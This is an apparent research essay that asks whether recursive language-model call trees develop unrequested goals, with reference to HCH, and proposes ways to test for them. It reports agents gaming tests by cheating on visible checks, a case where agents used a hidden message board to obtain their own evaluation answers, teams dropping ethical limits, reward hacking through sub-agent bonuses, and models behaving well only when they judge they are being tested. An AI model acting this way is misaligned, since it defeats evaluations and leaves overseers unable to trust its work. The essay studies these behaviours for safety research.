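| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Luna's 44% is probably so much higher than 7% because one sentence in the instructions explained that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

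Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

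These results show behaviour spreading between peers rather than a goal that belongs to a whole tree, since no agent divided up a task or handed part of it to another. The cheating in the networks also did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% vs. 32%), but the gap shrank when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% vs. 32%).

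The cheating also did not require a group. Agents that saw their own earlier cheat labelled "accepted" cheated again in 72 of 84 cases. A single call that reads such text will therefore often cheat, and the group exposes more calls to it. The experiments never removed established cheating from a network to see whether it would return.

The spread still matters for HCH because it is a simple case of a pattern passing through a group, one of the two ways Christiano described for the whole to become incorrigible. Weak HCH largely prevents this because its copies can't read each other's work, but it can still happen when sub-calls share a file.

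A real incident came closer to showing recovery. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used a hidden message board to coordinate while trying to get the answers to their own evaluation. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. But the evidence suggests agents found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so individual agents probably had this aim before they joined the group. Anderson expects such groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, but this one kept seeking only the evaluation answers.

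### Coordination that exists only in the group

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a way to measure structure that belongs to a group. In its experiment, ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 100 and everyone guesses 12, the total is 120. If everyone then guesses 8, the total is 80, and the group can swing back and forth indefinitely. To succeed, the agents have to respond differently from one another.

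Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. If you toss two coins, neither one alone tells you whether they match, but the two together do. One of the tests computes

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where I(A; B) is how much knowing A helps to predict B, Vₜ is the group's total error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the total predicts the next total better than the separate contributions of the individual guesses can explain. S can also miss real synergy, because when several agents provide the same information, the formula subtracts it several times.

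Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents and compared their scores with those from data shuffled to break the links between agents or between rounds. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant S on their own, fewer than the 5% that chance would produce in a well-calibrated test. The combined evidence from all the groups was very strong, but it consisted of many weak signals.

A third of the groups had plain instructions. In another third, each agent had a persona, and in the last third, agents with personas were also told to think about what the others might do. The joint guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in this last condition, and even there they were hardly better than those of the best pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Groups did better when their members both shared information and complemented each other,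 but neither alone predicted success.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment as an example of how to test whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. But the groups were coordinating towards a target Riedl had assigned, so their synergy was not a sign of an unrequested goal. Riedl also notes that synergy occurs in very simple systems. The method would be harder to apply to a call tree, because it requires repeated measurements of the same agents and many sub-calls answer only once.

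### Consistent errors and scattered errors

If long reasoning leads models to pursue wrong goals, they should tend to make the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

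Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also less consistent, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

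Critics dispute both the measure and the conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with almost no errors can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also notes that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied, agreeing that some of the writing overstated the implications and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure.

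According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the effect of longer reasoning may come from the questions. A long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it. A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

Applying the result to trees raises a further problem, because when a tree combines many answers, its mistakes may be more consistent than those of the calls inside it. The researchers found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. If a single answer has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9, then 90% of its error is variance. Averaging nine independent answers cuts the variance to 1, so the total error falls from 10 to 2, but half of the remaining error is bias.

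The calculation also can't identify a goal, because a habit or a dropped restriction can produce the same wrong result every time. A tree that steers toward a goal might take a different route on each run, so it makes sense to look for consistency in the final outcome rather than in the steps.

### What studies of hierarchies have measured

No 2026 study appears to have tested whether a recursive call tree has a goal of its own. Lyu and colleagues measured task success and the quality of delegation, and *Think, But Don't Overthink* measured accuracy, time and cost. Its examples of models that kept checking their work don't suggest that the calls were working towards a shared outcome.

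The closest study is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It compared single agents with teams on ten consulting projects and two programming tasks, all of which put business goals in tension with ethics. In the programming teams, project managers divided the work among coding agents. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails.

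The table shows how many points the teams gained or lost relative to single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting projects | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, single agents refused some consulting projects, but these refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap between single agents and teams on consulting tasks. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. Varying the consultancy's structure across 90 organisations made little difference. With the newer model, the gap nearly closed on two of the three kinds of task. The researchers found no general gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini.

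This study comes closer to the definition than Vaid's, because the same model behaved differently in a team, and the difference went in the same direction across a range of tasks. But the client had asked for the business result. According to the transcripts, agents with narrow subtasks tended to lose sight of the ethical limits, which is a dropped restriction. In the consultancy, some agents stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. This could come from a group protecting its goal, or equally from each agent trying to finish its own assignment. The researchers scored the finished work, so we can't tell from their results whether a team would return to an outcome after someone had diverted it.

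### A test for tree-level goals

Nobody can list in advance every goal a tree might have, so a test would need two stages. In the first, researchers would run a tree many times on unrelated planning tasks and record side effects, such as who received money, which permissions the model calls requested and what files they left behind. In the second, they would preregister any unrequested outcome that kept recurring and look for it again on new tasks.

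Every handoff would repeat the user's restrictions, and the documents would come from a fixed collection with no hidden instructions. To rule out a shared habit, the researchers would run single agents with the same documents, tools and token budget, and take a majority vote among them. They would also give individual calls their original handoffs and ask them to choose between Duval and an equally good firm.

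The disturbance would come halfway through. Researchers would replace every answer that mentioned Duval with an equally good one that named another firm. Changing only one branch wouldn't be enough, because Duval might survive in the others. Let pᵤ be the share of undisturbed runs that end with Duval, p_d the share of disturbed runs that do, and pₛ the share when a single agent continues from the same disturbed state. If pᵤ is greater than pₛ, a simple measure of recovery is

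R = (p_d − pₛ) / (pᵤ − pₛ).

Suppose the undisturbed tree chooses Duval in 80% of runs and the single agent chooses Duval in 20%. If the disturbed tree still chooses Duval in 70% of runs, R is 0.83, which is strong recovery. If it chooses Duval in only 25%, R is 0.08, and there is little sign of steering. The researchers could then cut the links between branches and repeat the test to see whether recovery depends on communication between them.

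Such a test is affordable. Researchers would need about 290 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. If every call above the bottom level starts five others, a tree with three levels below the root has 156 calls, so 290 runs would take about 45,000 calls.

A malign subcomputation seems most likely in trees that generate many procedures and keep those that score well, on tasks that no single call fully understands, so these trees would be the most informative to test. Researchers should first try the test on a tree known to have a goal of its own, such as an actor and a critic built from language-model calls, to check that the test can detect such a goal.

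## What a lack of observed goals does and does not prove

Nobody has yet shown a recursive call tree pursuing a goal of its own, but hardly anyone has looked for one. How reassuring this null result is depends on the studies' power, meaning their chance of detecting such goals if trees had them.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that large trees develop goals, and a test then finds none. If P is the probability before the test and w is the test's power, and the test never gives false alarms, the probability afterwards is

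P(1 − w) / (P(1 − w) + 1 − P).

The probability falls from 30% to about 29% with a power of 5%, and to about 8% with a power of 80%. The table also includes two people who start from different beliefs.

| Probability before the test | After a null result, 5% power | After a null result, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 7.9% |
| 60% | 58.8% | 23.1% |

The optimist and the pessimist start 50 points apart. The weak test narrows the gap to 49 points, and the strong test narrows it to 21. People with opposite views of HCH can therefore read the same studies and both reasonably keep their opinions.

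Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a version that allows for false alarms and repeated tests. If q₁ is the chance that a test reports a goal when there is one, and q₀ the chance that it reports one when there is none, then n independent null results multiply the odds by

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

When q₁ and q₀ are equal, this ratio is 1, and the tests provide no evidence however many are run. When q₁ is 5% and q₀ is zero, 32 independent tests have a combined power of about 80%. But if the goal appears only on tasks that take weeks, and every test uses tasks that take an hour, 32 tests are no better than one.

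To measure q₁, researchers need a positive control, a system already known to have a goal, such as the actor and critic built from language-model calls. Until someone tries a test on such a tree, nobody can say whether the test's power is closer to 5% or 80%.

Even a positive control can mislead if the real target behaves differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses a misaligned AI that can partly tell tests from real use. The paper shows that if real use usually contains clear signs that it is real, the AI can take their absence as a hint that it is being tested. The AI then behaves well until a clear sign appears, and extra tests may not make it any easier to catch. A sub-call that has to list three caterers has little information for telling a test from real use, but a root that reads the whole task may have enough.

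### Three hundred clean runs

Null results can also put an upper limit on how often a tree shows an unrequested goal. If it shows one in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 runs without one give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, the 95% limit after n such runs is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

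The limit holds only for independent runs. If researchers run 30 tasks ten times each, runs on the same task will tend to turn out alike. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the limit rises to roughly 5.5%. Counting calls instead of runs would be a worse mistake. In a tree of 156 calls, 300 runs involve 46,800 calls, but there are still only 300 chances for a whole tree to show a goal.

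The limit is also too loose to exclude rare goals. If a goal appeared in one run in 10,000, 300 runs would have a 97% chance of missing it. Kaur calculates that bringing that chance below 5% would take 29,956 clean runs, or about 4.7 million calls at 156 calls per run.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of run the researchers tested. Three hundred clean workshop plans set no limit for runs in which a tree designs a battery by generating thousands of procedures and keeping the best. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about behavioural tests in general.

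Published results of zero often omit the details needed for any of these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results from AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a Gemini report, the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. None of these counts can be used as a number of independent trials. A reported "0%" could also be rounded from a small positive rate.

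### How current systems differ from HCH

A study of language-model trees could be too reassuring about HCH if it misses goals that HCH would have, or too alarming if it finds goals that HCH would not have. The table gives the more likely error for each main difference between these trees and HCH.

| Difference from HCH | More likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The workers are trained models, not people | Too alarming | Training can give a model aims that a sensible person would not have |
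| Sub-calls often use a smaller model | Too reassuring | Weaker workers are worse at carrying out a long search |
| Recursion depth is rarely above three | Too reassuring | Some kinds of computation need many levels |
| Tasks are ordinary and short | Too reassuring | Workers seldom have to follow procedures they don't understand |
| All copies share weights that developers trained | Too alarming | A habit that training gave every copy can look like a goal of the tree |
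| Most studies score only accuracy | Too reassuring | A tree can complete its task and pursue something else as well |

Developers train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might suppress aims that a tree of people would develop. Small sub-models make a sustained goal less likely, but they also break more restrictions, as the mixed team in MasDrift did, and a careless observer could mistake these violations for a goal.

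Shared weights are the smallest departure from HCH, because its copies are identical too. Hugh's copies would all have his habits, and some of those might look like a goal of the tree. But some developers now train all the calls in a tree together so that the tree scores well, which nobody has done to Hugh.

A study that scores only accuracy might still reveal a goal, because researchers also read logs. Zhu and colleagues found agents that passed their whole task on to a child agent, and other researchers found models that kept checking finished work. They might have noticed a blatant goal in the same way, but they would probably have missed a mild one, such as a slight preference for one caterer, which shows up only when someone compares many runs.

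Deeper trees alone would not make the evidence much stronger. *Recursive Agent Optimization* allowed up to twelve levels in its tests, and its agents used as many as ten on crafting problems. On long documents, nearly all successful runs needed only one level of sub-agents. So the deepest trees appeared on a task whose goal is plain to every agent. The study recorded success, steps and time, but did not check for other goals.

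### The case that the evidence is reassuring

The failures that researchers have traced mostly have ordinary causes. Qwen3-Coder wrote faulty code, and supervisors in MasDrift left restrictions out of their handoffs. Neither failure requires a model to have a goal. Researchers could find these causes because they could read the messages passed between calls.

Christiano made a broader version of this argument in 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote that language-model agents consist of parts that solve tasks people can understand, and that these parts are connected in ways people can follow. Such an agent pursues a goal through steps that a person would rate highly, and even the models of the time would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. He also expected good scaffolding, the software around the model, to let developers reach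 any given level of ability with weaker models. That would make deception less likely, because he thought the risk depended on the complexity of the model that developers optimise as a whole.

He thought such agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which is behaviour that exploits flaws in how people score the work. Agents have since cheated in both Vaid's experiments and the OpenAI evaluation with the hidden message board. This is only partial evidence against him, because he was describing agents that choose steps a person would approve of, and he explicitly excluded systems that developers optimise end to end.

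A better objection is that groups can err in a consistent direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), three models discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected on them privately. Groups were more willing than single models to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many. Random noise would not push judgements one way. The paper concludes that aligning each model separately will not be enough in such cases. A shift in moral judgement is still much less than steady steering towards an outcome, but it shows that groups add more than noise.

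Readable messages also protect less than they seem to. Hubinger's proof about weak HCH uses only short, harmless questions, yet together they can carry out a computation that no worker understands. Christiano's post excludes this case, in which model calls are only "cogs in the Turing machine". Reading the messages also takes time. The test for tree-level goals in the previous section needs about 45,000 calls for each condition, which one person would need 750 hours to read at a minute per call. Readable records are a great help in tracing a failure that someone has already noticed, as with the school that received an immunisation record too early, but they help much less in ruling out one that nobody has thought to look for.

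### The case that the evidence hardly matters

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's worry can accept everything above and still hold it. On this view, the danger comes from powerful searches over procedures that no worker understands, and nobody has run such a search in a tree of the relevant size. A binary tree with ten levels below the root has 2,047 calls, while defenders of HCH have imagined trees with 10³⁰ workers. The recursive agents in *Recursive Agent Optimization* averaged only 694 steps on the hard crafting problems that both they and a single agent could solve.

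Theory gives this view some support. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that deep recursion adds power, and shallow trees can't show what that power would lead to.

A dangerous search can happen in a shallow tree. Suppose a root runs a loop in which sub-calls write 1,000 procedures, other sub-calls score them, and code keeps the best 50 as examples for the next round. A hundred rounds would take 200,000 sub-calls with only one level of recursion. Sub-calls cost about a tenth of a cent each in the run that labelled general-knowledge questions, and at that price the search would cost around $200. Longer procedures would cost more, but a research group could still easily afford the search.

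The studies published so far provide little evidence about strong search, but researchers can study it without waiting for enormous trees. They could run the loop for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds and check whether unrequested outcomes become more common. A steady rise would be a warning about larger searches. If the rate stayed flat, goals might still appear suddenly at some greater scale, as a pessimist could argue, but no null result can count against that claim unless the pessimist specifies the scale.

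### The dispute over end-to-end training

In the discussion of Christiano's 2023 post, a critic rejected the idea of agents made from understandable parts. The critic argued that splitting tasks among sub-processes barely improved performance on anything, and that Auto-GPT, a popular agent of the time that used this approach, did not really work. The critic expected progress to come from end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results in complicated environments and let it find its own methods. Such a model would plan more internally, its written reasoning would become less faithful, and it would be hard to audit.

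Christiano disagreed and offered to bet. He expected growing gaps between a model's immediate answers, its step-by-step reasoning and its use of tools. He gave a 50% chance that splitting tasks among workers with limited context would obviously help about as much as step-by-step reasoning. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference, and that models trained this way would still break tasks into pieces that people could at least superficially understand.

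If the critic is right, the recorded call trees are evidence about a kind of system that will not matter much. *Recursive Agent Optimization* is a useful comparison because it trained both single and recursive agents by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of tasks each kind of agent solved.

| Task | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, short context | 24 | 95 |
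| Crafting, long context | 73 | 96 |
| Hard crafting problems only, long context | 20 | 88 |
| Web research | 24 | 40 |

The long context was large enough for every crafting problem, so the recursive agents did not win merely by having more context space. The web research result is weaker evidence because it comes from 50 questions. Lyu and colleagues' results with the same training method support the same conclusion.

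Each side was partly right. End-to-end training made much more than a marginal difference, since untrained models gained little from delegating in Lyu and colleagues' tests. But splitting tasks still helped a great deal when both kinds of agent were trained this way. Christiano's 50% bet is harder to settle. On long documents, for example, the benefit of sub-calls ranged from large to negative.

Neither of them gave much weight to the possibility that models would be trained to split tasks, which is now common. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains the model that plans and delegates, but not the models that do the work. It rewards good results, low cost, and well-formed, executable plans. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) trains a similar planner on feedback from its sub-agents and on the final result. Each handoff specifies a subgoal, selected context, tools and a budget, so a person can still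 read the planner's instructions.

Readable handoffs alone do not restore Christiano's original argument. The systems above mostly reward results, and none of their rewards depends on whether a sensible person would have split the task that way. In the same discussion, Christiano favoured process-based training, which rewards steps that look sensible to an overseer, because he thought agents that avoided reinforcement learning altogether probably could not compete.

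Trained trees are poorer models of HCH than trees that developers only prompt, but they still provide some evidence about it. Christiano traced misalignment to specific optimisation pressures, and training a whole tree for results adds such a pressure. Trained trees should therefore be more likely to have unrequested goals than prompted trees of the same size. If a powerful test found no such goals in trained trees, that would be some reassurance about prompted ones. It would be much weaker evidence about HCH, where the feared pressure comes from the sheer size of the search.

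### What finding a goal would prove about HCH

A goal in a language-model tree would not automatically count against HCH, because it could come from the model's training. For example, *Recursive Agent Optimization* gave parent agents a bonus when their sub-agents succeeded, and compared two ways of calculating it. One used the share of sub-agents that succeeded, and the other used the number. With a weight of 0.4, a parent with ten successful sub-agents earns a bonus of 0.4 under the first rule and 4 under the second, compared with 1 for solving its own task.

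Under the second rule, agents launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and success on the actual task collapsed after about 40 training steps. One term in the reward caused this growth, and the other rule avoided the problem. In HCH, Hugh is not rewarded for the number of copies he consults. Someone who saw only the resulting trees might conclude that the system had a goal of growing, since the trees expanded steadily and no user had asked for it.

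Lyu and colleagues warn of a subtler version. In their system, the same weights solve subtasks, write the criteria for success and grade the results. If training rewarded the criteria based on the task score, they argue, solving and grading could adapt to each other, raising grades without improving the work. They prevent this by training the criteria against outside checks of which attempts succeeded. Without those checks, a whole tree might aim for high grades from its own grader. This would be a serious fault in the training method, which HCH does not have.

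Finding a goal is stronger evidence that the tree's structure produced it when researchers can rule out training as the cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the structure of a large tree produces goals whoever the workers are, and that a test would then find one 80% of the time. Suppose also that if the structure does not produce goals, training alone would make the test report one 50% of the time. A positive result then raises the 30% only to 41%. If better controls cut the 50% to 5%, the same result raises it to 87%.

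One control is to run the same tree with models from different developers, including some not trained to delegate. If the goal disappears when the model changes, the model is the likely source. If it persists, the tree's structure becomes a more likely source, but not a certain one, because models from different developers share many of the same mistakes.

The most direct control would replace the models with people who receive the same handoffs. At fifteen minutes per call, one run of a 156-call tree would take 39 hours of human work. A research group could manage a few such runs, but 290 of them would take more than 11,000 hours. It would take less time to use people only for the calls where the models seem to introduce the goal, and then check whether the remaining model calls reintroduce it.
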